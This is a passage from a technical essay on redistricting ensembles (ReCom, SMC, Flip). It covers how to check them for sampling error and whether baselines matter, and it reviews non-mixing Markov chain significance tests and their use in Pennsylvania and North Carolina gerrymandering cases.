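An ensemble can mislead in two ways. The sampler may miss its target distribution, because it ran too briefly or because its moves can't reach some of the permitted plans. Or it may match its target accurately, but the target may be a poor baseline. On the 4 by 4 grid, an analyst can avoid sampling error entirely by listing every plan, but the verdict on the four-square plan still depends on how much weight the analyst gives each plan.

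An analyst can check for sampling error by comparing runs that should agree, and more computing can fix any error found. More computing can't fix a poor baseline, so the analyst also tests whether the baseline matters by changing the target distribution and seeing whether the plan is still an outlier.

### Checking for sampling error

On a small problem, a sampler can be checked against the complete list of plans. Cannon and colleagues did this for reversible ReCom on the 7 by 7 grid, with the plans weighted by spanning trees. After 100 million proposals, the sample's histogram of cut edges looked identical to the true one. A sample can be this accurate without including most of the plans. Even a run a hundred times as long visited only about 18% of them.

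Nobody has such a list for a state, so analysts start several runs from different maps and compare the results. If the runs disagree, at least one of them has not converged. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run may be stuck in the same part of the space. On the 7 by 7 grid, two runs came to resemble each other at about the same pace as each came to resemble the truth, which gives some reassurance about relying on agreement.

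There are several ways to measure the disagreement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the maps in one run give Democrats six seats or fewer, compared with 34% in another, and no other cutoff shows a bigger difference, the distance is 0.04. The R-hat statistic, which the developers of SMC favour, depends mostly on averages. Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, give an approximation for two long runs:

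R-hat ≈ 1 + (difference between the means)² / (sum of the two variances)

The usual requirement is that R-hat stay below 1.05. If two runs each have a standard deviation of one seat, their averages can differ by 0.3 of a seat and still pass. Tapp and colleagues calculate that about 21 independent samples are enough for this accuracy. Getting the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two runs below 0.01 takes 15,094 independent samples.

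That difference matters because an outlier test depends on the tail of the distribution, and R-hat provides little information about the tail. Cannon and colleagues made eleven SMC runs of 50 plans each on the 7 by 7 grid, and 40 of the 55 pairs of runs passed the R-hat check. With 50 samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so an ensemble can pass this check and still be too small to flag anything at the 1% level.

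Random walks need a further check, because 20,000 successive maps carry less information than 20,000 independent draws. Let γ be the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between the score of one recorded map and the score of the next. Tapp and colleagues assume that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, which gives an effective sample size of

n_eff ≈ n × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

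Each of their ensembles holds 20,000 maps. For New York's 150-seat Assembly, ordinary ReCom had γ = 0.12 on the score that mixed most slowly, and an effective sample size of about 15,800. For reversible ReCom, γ was above 0.99 and the effective sample size was 46, even though the researchers recorded only every 50,000th step. A sample of 46 independent maps would contain, on average, less than one map from the most extreme 1%.

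An ensemble can appear representative on one score but not on another. Partisan scores often stabilize before the sample as a whole is representative. Cannon and colleagues therefore recommend checking cut edges when the target is the spanning tree distribution, because a score closely tied to the target is more likely to reveal a problem.

Counting repeated districts catches some failures that autocorrelation misses. If one district never changes while the rest of the map mixes well, most statewide scores will look fine. Flip can also produce thousands of districts that differ by a few precincts, which will show up in autocorrelation but not in a count of exact repeats. Some repeats are legitimate. When Tapp and colleagues used their strongest setting for keeping counties whole, a single district appeared in 18,651 of 20,000 maps of the North Carolina House. Such districts consist of one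 or more whole counties that happen to have the right population, and a human mapmaker would probably keep them together too.

### Repetition in SMC samples

SMC is especially prone to repetition because its maps descend from shared partial maps. Cannon, DeFord and Duchin, in *Repetition Effects in a Sequential Monte Carlo Sampler*, work out how much repetition to expect from the family tree alone. Suppose each of 5,000 maps picks its parent at random from the 5,000 partial maps of the previous round. The chance that nobody picks a given parent is (1 − 1/5000)^5000, or about 37%, so about 63% of the parents have descendants. Only that 63% matters when looking back another round, where the share with surviving descendants falls to 47%, then to 37%, and so on. For large samples, each share follows from the one after it:

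share in the earlier round ≈ 1 − e^(−share in the later round)

By this estimate, about 11% of the districts drawn first remain in the final maps when a state has 18 districts, about 3% when it has 63, and 1% when it has 203, so each remaining district must appear many times. The researchers then ran the actual software 1,000 times for each of five real problems, with 5,000 maps per run.

| Map | Districts | Average copies of a district, predicted | Average copies, observed | Copies of the most repeated district, average over runs |
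|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Congress | 18 | 9 | 18 | 499 |
| New Mexico, Senate | 42 | 22 | 122 | 1,897 |
| California, Congress | 52 | 27 | 519 | 3,105 |
| New York, Senate | 63 | 32 | 785 | 3,351 |
| Pennsylvania, House | 203 | 102 | 4,905 | 4,977 |

The observed repetition is much worse than predicted because SMC does not choose parents with equal probability. In one round of a New Mexico run, some partial maps were over 100 times as likely as others to become parents. Cannon, DeFord and Duchin prove that repetition is lowest when all partial maps are equally likely to be chosen. An early district can also leave the rest of the state hard to divide, which eliminates more lines of descent.

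If a fifth of the maps descend from one partial map, a single early choice strongly influences a fifth of the scores, and an estimate of how many neutral maps lie beyond a 1% cutoff is nearly worthless. The central limit theorem for the original SMC algorithm does not rule this out. Cannon, DeFord and Duchin prove that the same theorem holds for a deliberately defective sampler that puts, for example, 40 copies of one map into a sample of 10,000. Published SMC ensembles, at about 5,000 maps, are far from the limit that the theorem describes.

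The software warns users when diversity is low. The warning appeared in 984 of the 1,000 New York runs and in every run for the Pennsylvania House, but in only 19 of the 1,000 runs for Pennsylvania's congressional districts. One congressional district appeared in 2,866 of 5,000 maps without triggering a warning. Counting exact duplicates is also easy to defeat. According to Cannon, DeFord and Duchin, an expert in a New Mexico case slightly altered the district boundaries in an SMC sample to be able to say that no two districts were identical.

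These figures describe the older algorithm. O'Sullivan and colleagues have since proved a stronger form of convergence, and their version includes merge-and-split steps that address this problem. Until someone repeats the 1,000-run experiment with the new software, it is sensible to count repeated districts in every SMC ensemble and to be wary of SMC results for chambers with many districts. Cannon and colleagues' tests on a 50 by 50 grid support that caution. With 100,000 maps, the older SMC came reasonably close to the other samplers for 10 districts but did much worse for 25 and 50.

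### Maps that ReCom cannot leave

ReCom has a different weakness. It makes progress only when a random spanning tree of two merged districts has a link whose removal divides the population evenly. Gold (2026), in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, constructs maps where this almost never happens.

The construction uses three districts on a square grid. Only two pairs touch, and merging either pair produces the same shape, in which a long ladder two cells wide joins two large regions and a third region is attached to the middle of the ladder by a single cell. None of the three regions contains half the population, even with the whole ladder added. An even split therefore has to divide one of the two end regions and run both new districts along the ladder side by side, one on each rail. This is possible only if the spanning tree has almost no rungs there, because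 a rung would join the two rails.

Random spanning trees nearly always contain rungs. For each successive pair of rungs, the probability that the tree contains both is at least 1/9, whatever happened earlier on the ladder. If the ladder extends m columns on each side of its middle, the probability that a tree has an acceptable cut is at most

2 × (8/9)^(m/2)

With m = 400, this is less than one in 8 billion. The expected waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the grid, so ReCom does not mix rapidly from every starting map. Allowing moderately unequal populations doesn't help. The maps are also fairly compact by the cut-edge measure, so a compactness rule would not necessarily exclude them.

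Gold's result concerns the worst case. It does not show whether a run on a real state would ever reach such a map, and an analyst who started from one would notice that nothing was changing. It would be more serious if runs from the usual starting points never reached a large group of ordinary maps. That would bias the ensemble without any obvious sign, and one critic of ReCom argues that it happens.

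### The 25-tract test

*Is the Science of Redistricting Possible in an Adversarial Legal System?* (Tam, 2026) tests ReCom and SMC on a problem with a known answer: dividing 25 census tracts in Florida into three districts. There are 141,197,991,025 ways to sort the tracts into three groups. In 117,688 of them every district is connected, and in 927 of those the populations are also within 10% of equal. Tam computed a partisan score for all 927 maps and compared these scores with those of maps from each sampler.

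Neither sampler reproduced the distribution. SMC found maps across the whole range of scores but in the wrong proportions, while ReCom seemed to miss some kinds of map altogether. A third algorithm, EMCMC, which Tam co-developed, matched the 927 closely. Tam's explanation is that the permitted maps form islands. A sampler can move within an island by making small changes, but it needs larger jumps to reach another island. EMCMC has an optimization routine for making these jumps.

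Tam gave all 927 maps equal weight, which ReCom was never meant to do. Its developers wrote that it "cannot (and should not)" target the uniform distribution, as Tam acknowledges. SMC usually targets the spanning tree distribution, so it too should produce some maps more often than others. Even a perfect sampler of that distribution would fail Tam's test, so the mismatch in SMC's proportions is not evidence of sampling error. A test for sampling error would weight each map by its spanning tree count and repeat the comparison.

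ReCom's missing maps are harder to dismiss. The spanning tree distribution gives every connected map some probability, so a long enough run should find them all. The missing maps may have had such low weights that they never came up, or they may be unreachable. The island argument alone doesn't settle this, because it concerns small changes and ReCom redraws two of the three districts at every step. A computer could settle it by listing every possible ReCom move among the 927 maps, as Cannon and colleagues did for the much larger 7 by 7 grid.

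Tam makes a good case that success on grids is not enough to validate a sampler. Grid cells all have the same population, whereas real tracts and precincts vary, which makes it harder to get from one balanced map to another. SMC's developers validated their method on a 6 by 6 grid and several small pieces of real geography, and Tam asks why developers keep testing new methods on new problems instead of the old ones. When a sampler works on one problem and fails on another, we need to know why.

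Tam also establishes that an ensemble from ReCom or SMC does not represent all legal maps equally. An expert who uses such an ensemble to tell a court that a plan is extreme "among all legal maps" is claiming too much. The expert can say only that the plan is extreme under a distribution that favours compact districts. ReCom's defenders are right that equal weighting is a poor baseline too, but that doesn't show that spanning trees give the right amount of weight to compactness.

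The spanning tree preference can also affect features other than shape. Eichenlaub, in an undergraduate research summary from Bowdoin College, compared it with a target defined directly on the maps. When a city's population fitted exactly into one or more districts, the spanning tree version was significantly more likely to keep the city whole, although this wasn't one of its criteria. There was no notable difference for other cities. Such a preference could help or hurt a party whose voters live in cities, so measuring its effect on partisan scores requires experiments on real states.

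### What happened in 315 ensembles

Tapp and colleagues ran the largest such experiment. They used seven states (Florida, Illinois, Michigan, New York, North Carolina, Ohio and Wisconsin) and three chambers in each: the congressional delegation and the upper and lower houses of the state legislature. For each of the 21 combinations they built 15 ensembles:

- five with the default version of ReCom, each from a different starting map;
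- three with variants that choose the districts to merge, the spanning tree, or both in a different way;
- one with reversible ReCom;
- four that favour whole counties, with increasing strength;
- two with a tighter or looser population tolerance.

That makes 315 ensembles of 20,000 maps each. For most of them, the researchers ran a walk of 50 million steps and kept every 2,500th map. The reversible version ran for a billion steps.

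Comparing the five default ensembles with each other shows how much sampling error remains. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between any two of them was below 0.026 for every state, chamber and score. Much larger differences between other ensembles must therefore come mainly from their different target distributions. Reversible ReCom is the exception, because its effective sample sizes were sometimes tiny.

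Population tolerance hardly mattered. The default was 1% for Congress and 5% for state legislatures, and the researchers also tried 0.5 and 1.5 times those values. The average number of Democratic seats never changed by more than 0.09. This is convenient because samplers run more easily with a loose tolerance, and analysts often use one looser than the law allows.

Keeping counties whole mattered much more. The version of ReCom used here gives each link between precincts a random weight between 0 and 1, then draws the spanning tree with the lowest total weight. To keep counties whole, it adds a surcharge to the weight of links that cross a county line. With a surcharge of 1, these links all weigh more than any link inside a county, so the tree crosses county lines only where it has to. The table shows the effect of raising the surcharge from 0 to 1. A district is competitive if both parties'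 shares are between 45% and 55%.

| Chamber | Districts | Change in average Democratic seats | Change in average competitive districts | Largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for a competitive district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Congress | 28 | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.29 |
| Illinois, House | 118 | −0.35 | +1.65 | 0.26 |
| Michigan, House | 110 | +0.48 | +0.76 | 0.26 |
| North Carolina, House | 120 | +0.74 | −0.44 | 0.21 |
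| Ohio, Congress | 15 | 0.00 | −0.76 | 0.25 |
| Wisconsin, Congress | 8 | −0.34 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Wisconsin, Assembly | 99 | +0.69 | −2.76 | 0.47 |

The last column compares districts of the same rank, such as the fiftieth most Republican district in each map, and shows the distance for the competitive rank that moved most. Tapp and colleagues find that readers begin to see the difference on a chart when the distance exceeds roughly 0.1. The average across all 21 combinations was 0.23. For the Wisconsin Assembly, changing the county setting would visibly change a chart of ranked vote shares, which is a common exhibit in court.

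Favouring whole counties can shift seats towards either party, so no simple correction is available. It helped Democrats in the Wisconsin Assembly but hurt them in Wisconsin's congressional districts, although the voters and county lines were the same. Averaged over all 21 combinations, the effect was only a tenth of a seat in the Democrats' favour. Changing the ReCom variant usually had a smaller effect than favouring whole counties, but it reached 0.56 of a seat in the New York Assembly.

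One score did move in a fairly consistent direction. The average margin is the mean amount by which winners' vote shares exceed 50%, and it tended to rise as maps became more compact or split fewer counties. The algebra explains why. Let V be the Democrats' statewide share, and let S_D and S_R be the shares of all votes that are surplus votes in districts won by Democrats and Republicans. If turnout is equal across districts, then V = 0.5 + S_D − S_R, and so

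average margin = S_D + S_R = (0.5 − V) + 2 × S_D

Suppose V is 45%. Districts that sprawl across the whole state would each be about 45% Democratic, so Republicans would win them all and S_D would be zero. Compact districts pick up Democratic strongholds, which raises S_D and with it the average margin. The number of Democratic seats, however, may rise when compact districts first capture the strongholds and fall when they start to pack Democrats into fewer districts. A sampler that favors compact districts should therefore shift the baseline for average margin in a known direction, but analysts who count seats have to measure the effect state by state.

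### Samplers with the same verdict

Samplers can produce different baselines and still give the same verdict, as Krongard (2026) found in *Algorithmic Fingerprints in Redistricting Ensembles*, a senior thesis at Princeton. Krongard generated 10,000 maps each with Flip, ReCom and SMC under identical constraints in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Maryland, then trained classifiers to identify which algorithm had made a given map. The classifiers performed well above chance, relying on compactness and cut edges, while partisan measures contributed almost nothing. The same enacted maps from the 2010s were outliers under all three samplers.

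This is good evidence that a clear verdict doesn't depend on which sampler is used, particularly because Flip has a very different target. It is weaker evidence about close cases, because a classifier has to guess the source of one map at a time, and small shifts are hard to detect from a single map. If two bell-shaped distributions of seats differ by half a standard deviation, the best possible classifier that sees only the seats is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the same shift can make maps beyond an extreme cutoff several times more common. The enacted maps were also easy tests in at least one state, since both of North Carolina's were more extreme on the vote-share score than every map in the 2019 ensemble.

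Cannon and colleagues obtained a similar result for Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts with five samplers: reversible ReCom, forest ReCom, SMC and two variants of ordinary ReCom. They made ten ensembles with each sampler, and the average number of Democratic seats was about the same in all of them. The choice of election made a bigger difference. Democrats won 49.65% of the two-party vote for president in 2016 and 49.28% for the Senate, but the average neutral map gave them 7.0 seats with the presidential votes and 5.8 with the Senate votes. All five samplers target the spanning tree distribution or something close to it, so their agreement is evidence against sampling error but doesn't test the choice of baseline.

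The same comparison included a human control, a congressional map that an eighth-grade class in Pennsylvania had drawn without partisan data. This map produced the ensemble's most common number of Democratic seats under both elections. Two maps by the Republican legislature, one much more compact than the other, favoured Republicans more than most maps in the ensemble did.

### Rival experts in Pennsylvania

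Experts who study the same state can reach opposite conclusions. After the 2020 census, Pennsylvania's reapportionment commission drew a new map for the 203-seat state House, and both parties commissioned ensembles. Dingus, Zhu and Gonatas (2022) tried to reproduce them in *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses*. Kosuke Imai's ensemble, for the Democrats, centred on 107 Democratic seats. Michael Barber's, for the Republicans, centred on 97, and the two did not overlap. Imai counted 106 Democratic seats in the commission's preliminary map and Barber counted 107, so the map was ordinary by Imai's baseline but about ten seats too Democratic by Barber's.

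Much of the gap came from the score. Imai counted the seats won in each past election and averaged the counts. Barber added up the votes from all the elections first, then counted seats once. If party A wins a district by 51 to 49 in four elections and loses the fifth by 20 to 80, averaging gives it four-fifths of a seat. Adding the votes gives party B the whole seat, by 276 to 224. In Dingus and colleagues' own ensembles, switching from averages to added votes usually lowered the Democratic total, sometimes by almost five seats.

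Imai's result fell among their estimates, but Barber's 97 seats was lower than anything they could produce with added votes, where their runs averaged between about 100 and 105. They did reproduce Barber's result for Congress, 8.4 Democratic seats. They lacked precinct data for some of the elections that both experts had used and substituted a set of elections with a similar statewide vote, so an undetected difference in the data may explain part of the gap with Barber's 97.

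Their own House ensembles were not fully reliable either. Pennsylvania's constitution forbids splitting counties and municipalities unless absolutely necessary, and the state has 2,570 municipalities. These rules greatly slowed the random walks. With one software package, runs that began at the commission's map averaged about 2.5 more Democratic seats than runs that began at a Republican alternative. With another package, the difference was about 1.5 seats. In one pair of runs, the averages were 107.15 and 104.67, with standard deviations below one seat. By the formula above, R-hat would be about 5, far above the limit of 1.05, because the results still depended on the starting map.

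SMC does not need a starting map, but it failed to converge for the House. Imai had got around this by sampling five densely populated regions separately and then joining them to the rest of the state. The resulting ensemble agreed with the others, though Dingus and colleagues note that joining the regions may have introduced distortions. In this dispute, the experts disagreed more because of the score than because of the spanning tree distribution, and the strict rules made sampling error a larger problem than it was for Congress.

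### When a verdict survives

Whether changing the sampler changes the verdict depends on how far the baseline moves relative to the plan's distance from it. Suppose the neutral scores follow a bell curve, and a different but equally defensible target shifts the curve half a standard deviation towards the actual plan. A plan that was 4 standard deviations out is now 3.5 out. Its p-value rises from 0.003% to 0.02%, so it is still an outlier. A plan that was 2.5 standard deviations out is now 2 out, and its p-value rises from 0.6% to 2.3%, so it no longer counts as an outlier at a 1% cutoff.

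For North Carolina's 2016 congressional map, whether the choice of sampler could change the verdict depends on the score. The map's seat count was so close to a 1% cutoff that a very small shift in the baseline could move it across. Its ranked vote shares were extreme enough that a modest shift would be unlikely to change the verdict.

Claims about a whole chamber are also safer than claims about particular districts. The strongest county setting moved the average number of Democratic seats in the Wisconsin Assembly by only 0.69 out of 99, but it drastically changed the distribution of vote shares in one competitive rank. An expert who calls a map suspicious because one close district is a few points too Republican needs to show that the finding holds under a different county setting. The legally correct setting is seldom obvious, so the analyst should run the test under several reasonable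 ones and report all the results, including the least extreme.

None of this helps if runs with the same target disagree. The Pennsylvania House ensembles differed by more than two seats depending on the starting map, so a plan that is an outlier in one run could be ordinary in another. A p-value from either run would reflect the starting map as well as the rules. Strict constraints and large numbers of districts make such disagreement more likely. When it occurs, the analyst needs either a better sampler or a test that doesn't require a representative sample.

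## Can a plan be tested when no representative sample can be drawn?

A random walk that never mixes can still provide a valid p-value. If the actual plan is an ordinary draw from the target distribution, small random changes should sometimes make its score more extreme and sometimes less. A plan whose score falls back almost as soon as the changes begin, and hardly ever recovers, is unlikely to be such a draw. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2017), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, turned this idea into a test:

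1. Start at the actual plan.
2. Make k small random changes, one after another, keeping every plan within the stated constraints. Choose k in advance.
3. Compute the score of all k + 1 plans, including the actual one.
4. Let ε be the fraction of these plans whose scores are at least as extreme as the actual plan's, counting the actual plan itself.

The p-value is then at most √(2ε), however slowly the walk mixes. If one plan in 100 million is as extreme as the actual plan, ε is 10⁻⁸ and p is at most √(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 0.00014.

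Because of the square root, reducing p by a factor of ten means reducing ε by a factor of a hundred. A p-value of 0.01 already requires an ε of 0.00005, or one plan in 20,000. The test is still practical because the walk can use Flip, whose one-precinct moves take so little computation that an ordinary personal computer can make a trillion of them. Flip's slow mixing does not invalidate the result here.

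### Why the bound holds

The theorem applies to reversible Markov chains, which are random walks that satisfy detailed balance and whose next step depends only on the current plan. A walk is stationary if it starts with a random draw from the stationary distribution, because it then has that distribution after every step. On a reversible stationary walk, any sequence of plans is exactly as probable as the same sequence in reverse. The theorem assumes nothing else about the walk, which need not be able to reach every permitted plan.

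The proof is simplest when the actual plan is more extreme than every other plan on its walk. For any plan s, let q(s) be the probability that a k-step walk from s meets no plan at least as extreme as s. The aim is to show that q(s) is small on average when s is drawn from the stationary distribution.

Consider a stationary walk with k + 1 positions, and suppose that s is at one of them. Because the walk is reversible, the steps before s, read backwards, behave like a walk that starts at s. The steps after s behave like another, independent walk from s. Neither has more than k steps, so each of them misses every plan as extreme as s with probability at least q(s). The probability that s is the most extreme plan on the whole walk is therefore at least q(s)². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so at every position this probability averages at least (average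 q)². But only one position can hold the most extreme plan, so the probabilities for all the positions add up to at most 1:

(k + 1) × (average q)² ≤ 1

The average of q is thus at most 1/√(k + 1), which equals √ε because ε is 1/(k + 1) here. The general proof allows up to ℓ rivals on each side of s, so up to 2ℓ on the whole walk, and this doubling produces the 2 in √(2ε).

The value of p can be much larger than ε, although the two would be equal for independent samples. Chikina and colleagues give an example in which the numbers from 0 to N − 1 are arranged in a circle, each number is its own score, and each step goes up or down by one with equal probability. The starting point is the lowest number on the walk if the first step goes up and the walk never returns. For a long walk of k steps on a much larger circle, the probability of this is about 1/√(2πk). With 10,000 steps it is 0.4%, forty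 times the 0.01% that an analyst would report by treating the steps as independent samples. The theorem's bound is 1.4%. A sharper proof might reduce the constant, but no bound that holds for all reversible walks can shrink much faster than √ε.

The theorem can also expose a sampler that has not mixed. Suppose one team runs a walk for a billion steps and believes that it has mixed. A second team continues from the last map and finds that the scores drift steadily in one direction. If the second walk's starting map has a score in the most extreme fraction ε of that walk (making it an ε-outlier), either the first walk had not mixed or an event with a probability of at most about √(2ε) has occurred.

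Failing to find an outlier proves much less than finding one, because the walk may have stayed too close to its starting point to reach less extreme plans. In *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) used deliberately biased maps to study how often the test detects a biased plan.

### Removing the square root

The square root arises because the test puts the actual plan at one end of the walk. In 1989, Besag and Clifford published two tests that avoid the square root, but Chikina, Frieze and Pegden did not know of them in 2017.

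In the serial test, the analyst picks a random whole number ξ between 0 and k, then runs one walk of ξ steps and another of k − ξ steps, both from the actual plan. Together they form a single k-step walk with the actual plan at a random position. Under the null hypothesis, this walk is stationary and the actual plan is equally likely to be at any position on it. The chance that the plan's score is among the most extreme fraction ε is therefore at most ε, so a plan that does score there has a p-value of at most ε. If the actual plan is the most extreme of 10,000 maps, p is 0.0001 instead of 0.014.

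The parallel test suits an analyst with many computers. The analyst runs a k-step walk from the actual plan to a hub, then runs many independent k-step walks from the hub and compares the actual plan only with the plans where those walks end. Because the walks are reversible, the actual plan can be treated as the end of another walk from the hub. It is therefore exchangeable with the other endpoints, and the rank p-value from the first section is valid even if the walks have not mixed. This avoids the false alarms that Barber and Ramdas found when every comparison walk began at the observation under test. The walks still need to be long enough to reach plans that differ from the actual one, or the test will have little chance of detecting anything.

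*Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests* (Howes, 2023) reviews both tests and introduces a method that unifies them. *Separating Effect from Significance in Markov Chain Tests* (Chikina, Frieze, Mattingly and colleagues, 2019) proposes another combination, which makes more comparisons with distant plans when several processors are available. It also proves a bound that needs no random position. If two independent walks of k steps each start at the actual plan, the probability that this plan is an ε-outlier among all the plans on both walks is less than 2ε. The bound is nearly as strong as the serial test and easier to explain to a judge, because it describes what happens when someone makes two separate series of random changes to the plan.

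### How unusual, and how certain

All these tests combine how unusual the plan is and how sure the analyst can be of that in one p-value. The distinction mattered in a lawsuit that the nonprofit Common Cause filed in 2018 against North Carolina's state legislative maps. State rules divide the state into clusters of counties, and mapmakers draw the districts of each cluster separately. The question was therefore whether the map as a whole had been gerrymandered, and also which clusters had been.

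In one run of Pegden's analysis of the whole state House map, 99.999994% of the comparison maps favoured Republicans less than the enacted map did, so ε was 0.00000006 and p was about 0.00035. A single cluster allows far fewer possible maps. For the cluster of Forsyth and Yadkin counties, Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2020) report 32 runs with ε near 0.002 in the final text of the same paper. The enacted districts were more partisan than about 99.8% of the alternatives, but √(2ε) is about 0.06, which would fail a 5% cutoff.

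Repeating this test would not help, because its null hypothesis is that the plan is one random draw, and starting more walks from the same plan doesn't repeat the draw. If the plan happened to be unusual, it would look unusual in every walk.

The many-walk method tests a different hypothesis, about a plan's fragility. This is the probability that the plan is an ε-outlier among the plans on a random k-step walk starting from it. Every permitted plan has a definite fragility, even if nobody can calculate it. A plan is an (ε, α)-outlier if its fragility is in the top fraction α among all permitted plans, weighted by the target distribution. For example, α = 0.01 means the most fragile 1%. The null hypothesis is that the plan is not an (ε, α)-outlier, and each new walk provides more evidence about its fragility.

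The proof builds on the two-walk bound. A plan with fragility f is an ε-outlier on two independent walks with probability f², and the average of f² over all permitted plans is at most 2ε. If the actual plan is outside the most fragile fraction α, at least a fraction α of plans are as fragile as it is, so αf² can't exceed 2ε. Its own fragility is therefore at most √(2ε/α), and the probability that it is an ε-outlier on all m walks is at most

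p = (2ε/α)^(m/2)

In the Forsyth–Yadkin runs, the largest ε was 0.0027. Setting α at 0.01 gives p = (0.0054/0.01)^16, or about 0.00005, assuming that the 32 runs were independent and equally long. This is strong statistical support for the finding that these districts are among the most fragile 1% of permitted plans for the cluster. More walks would reduce p further without changing α, but they could not support an arbitrarily small α, because the formula is useful only when α is greater than 2ε, which is 0.54% here.

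An analyst cannot validly choose the combination of ε and α with the lowest p-value after seeing the 32 results. Chikina and colleagues avoid this by deciding in advance which ε in the ordered list to use, such as the largest.

Separate clusters help when the question concerns the whole state, because an analyst can combine any map of one cluster with any map of the others. Ten steps in each of five clusters produce 11 versions of each cluster, counting the original, so 50 steps yield 11⁵ = 161,051 statewide maps. The serial test's bound of ε still holds for these combinations if the enacted plan has an independent random position on each cluster's walk.

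### Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map

In 2012 Pennsylvania's Democratic candidates for the US House won 50.20% of the vote and five seats, while Republicans won 48.77% and 13 seats. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden used the state's congressional map to illustrate their theorem, and Pegden then analysed it as an expert witness for the petitioners challenging it in state court. His report, *Pennsylvania’s Congressional districting is an outlier* (Pegden, 2017), describes eight runs under different constraints. Six had about 1.1 trillion steps each. The other two had half as many steps and used a stricter population limit, which slowed the computation.

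The theorem removes the need for mixing, but a baseline must still be chosen. Pegden used the uniform distribution over all maps that met the constraints. Maps sampled uniformly tend to be about as contorted as the limits on shape allow, and Pegden set those limits only 2% to 3% looser than the enacted map's figures. The enacted Pennsylvania map was therefore compared with maps about as contorted as itself, so anything suspicious about it had to be something other than its contorted shape.

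Pegden measured partisan bias as the difference between the median and the mean of the districts' vote shares. In the first section's five-district example of packing, party A's median share is 43% and its mean share is 52%, a difference of 9 points to its disadvantage. A second score, the variance of the districts' vote shares, measured how uncompetitive the districts were. Seat counts would have worked badly because most small changes to a map leave every seat with the same party. A great many maps on the walk would then tie with the actual plan, making ε large.

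The vote data came from the 2010 US Senate race, a statewide contest with no incumbent, and were among the most recent the mapmakers had. An imperfect measure of voters' preferences makes this test less sensitive but does not invalidate the p-value, because the theorem holds for any score the analyst fixes in advance.

| Population limit | Limit on shape | Keeps intact counties whole? | Keeps District 2 as it is? | ε, partisan bias | p, partisan bias | p, uncompetitive districts |
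|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Total perimeter | No | No | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000034 | 0.00025 |
| 2% | Average compactness | No | No | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000034 | 0.000011 |
| 2% | Total perimeter | Yes | No | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000051 | 0.00025 |
| 2% | Average compactness | Yes | No | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00000058 | 0.000029 |
| 2% | Total perimeter | Yes | Yes | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000032 | 0.0000032 |
| 2% | Average compactness | Yes | Yes | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000045 | 0.0000031 |
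| 1% | Total perimeter | Yes | Yes | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000028 | 0.0000045 |
| 1% | Average compactness | Yes | Yes | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000033 | 0.0000044 |

Under the county rule, the walk could not split any county that the enacted map had left whole. Pegden kept District 2, which had a majority of minority voters, unchanged in half the runs in case the mapmakers had drawn it to comply with the Voting Rights Act. None of these choices affected the conclusion. The number of tests doesn't explain it either, since multiplying the largest of the 16 p-values by 16 gives only 0.004. In the fourth run, the enacted map was more biased than every other map on the walk.

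Pegden told the court that the map was a "gross outlier with respect to partisan bias" among all possible maps of Pennsylvania, and that someone had "very carefully crafted" it to secure a Republican advantage. His report calls a map gerrymandered only if it favours one party, small random changes rapidly reduce that advantage, and the overwhelming majority of alternative maps show these two features less strongly.

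Pegden also told the court that political geography could not have caused the result. Geography can make typical maps favour one party, but it cannot make them local outliers, because the theorem limits the proportion of maps that can lose their advantage so readily, whatever the state's geography.

### The dispute over local outliers

In *Understanding Significance Tests From a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims*, Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo (2019) accept the theorem and its proof but object to what Pegden told the court. A local outlier has an extreme score among the plans that its own walk reaches, but it is not a global outlier if its score is ordinary among all permitted plans.

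Their example uses the 25 Florida tracts from the previous section, which have 927 permitted maps. They ran two walks of 10,000 steps, moving one tract at a time. One walk visited 486 maps and could never reach a group of maps with higher partisan scores. Its highest-scoring maps, at about 0.16, were local outliers but not global ones, because they were extreme among the maps within reach but not among all 927. The other walk alternated between two maps that were cut off from the rest. If both maps in such a pair had scores near 0.23, they would be global outliers but not local ones, so the test would flag neither.

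Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo expect a map with a score of 0.16 to give a highly significant result, but the √(2ε) rule is too conservative to produce one on such a small problem. If the walk spends equal time at each of 486 maps, even the most extreme map accounts for 1/486 of the steps in the long run, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. Their logical point doesn't depend on this number, and on a state map a disconnected region could be large enough to produce a tiny p-value.

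Tam, who co-wrote the 2019 critique under the name Cho, found a real example in the Pennsylvania case. Moon Duchin, an expert for the state's governor, applied the local test to both the enacted map and the governor's proposed replacement. The enacted map had a mean–median score of about 0.06, far beyond the scores of its comparison maps. The governor's map scored 0.03, which was ordinary among its own comparison maps, but Tam points out that it would have been extreme among the enacted map's. The same amount of partisan bias could therefore count as evidence of gerrymandering or as ordinary, depending on which map was tested. The two comparison sets would have matched if both walks had mixed under the same constraints, so either at least one walk had not mixed or the constraints differed.

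Tam also doubts that the comparison maps could be as Duchin described them. If each differed from the enacted map by a single precinct, it is hard to believe that trillions of them would all score 0.03 or less. This objection is weaker, because in the published test the changes accumulate. In three of the four runs in the 2017 paper, no map as extreme as the enacted one on the mean–median score appeared after the first 2.1 million steps. Those steps are about 0.0002% of the walk, too few to see on a chart of the whole run, so Duchin's chart is unsurprising if that walk worked the same way. However, "similar" is a poor description of the comparison maps, because most are many millions of steps away from the enacted map. They are also not a representative sample of all permitted maps.

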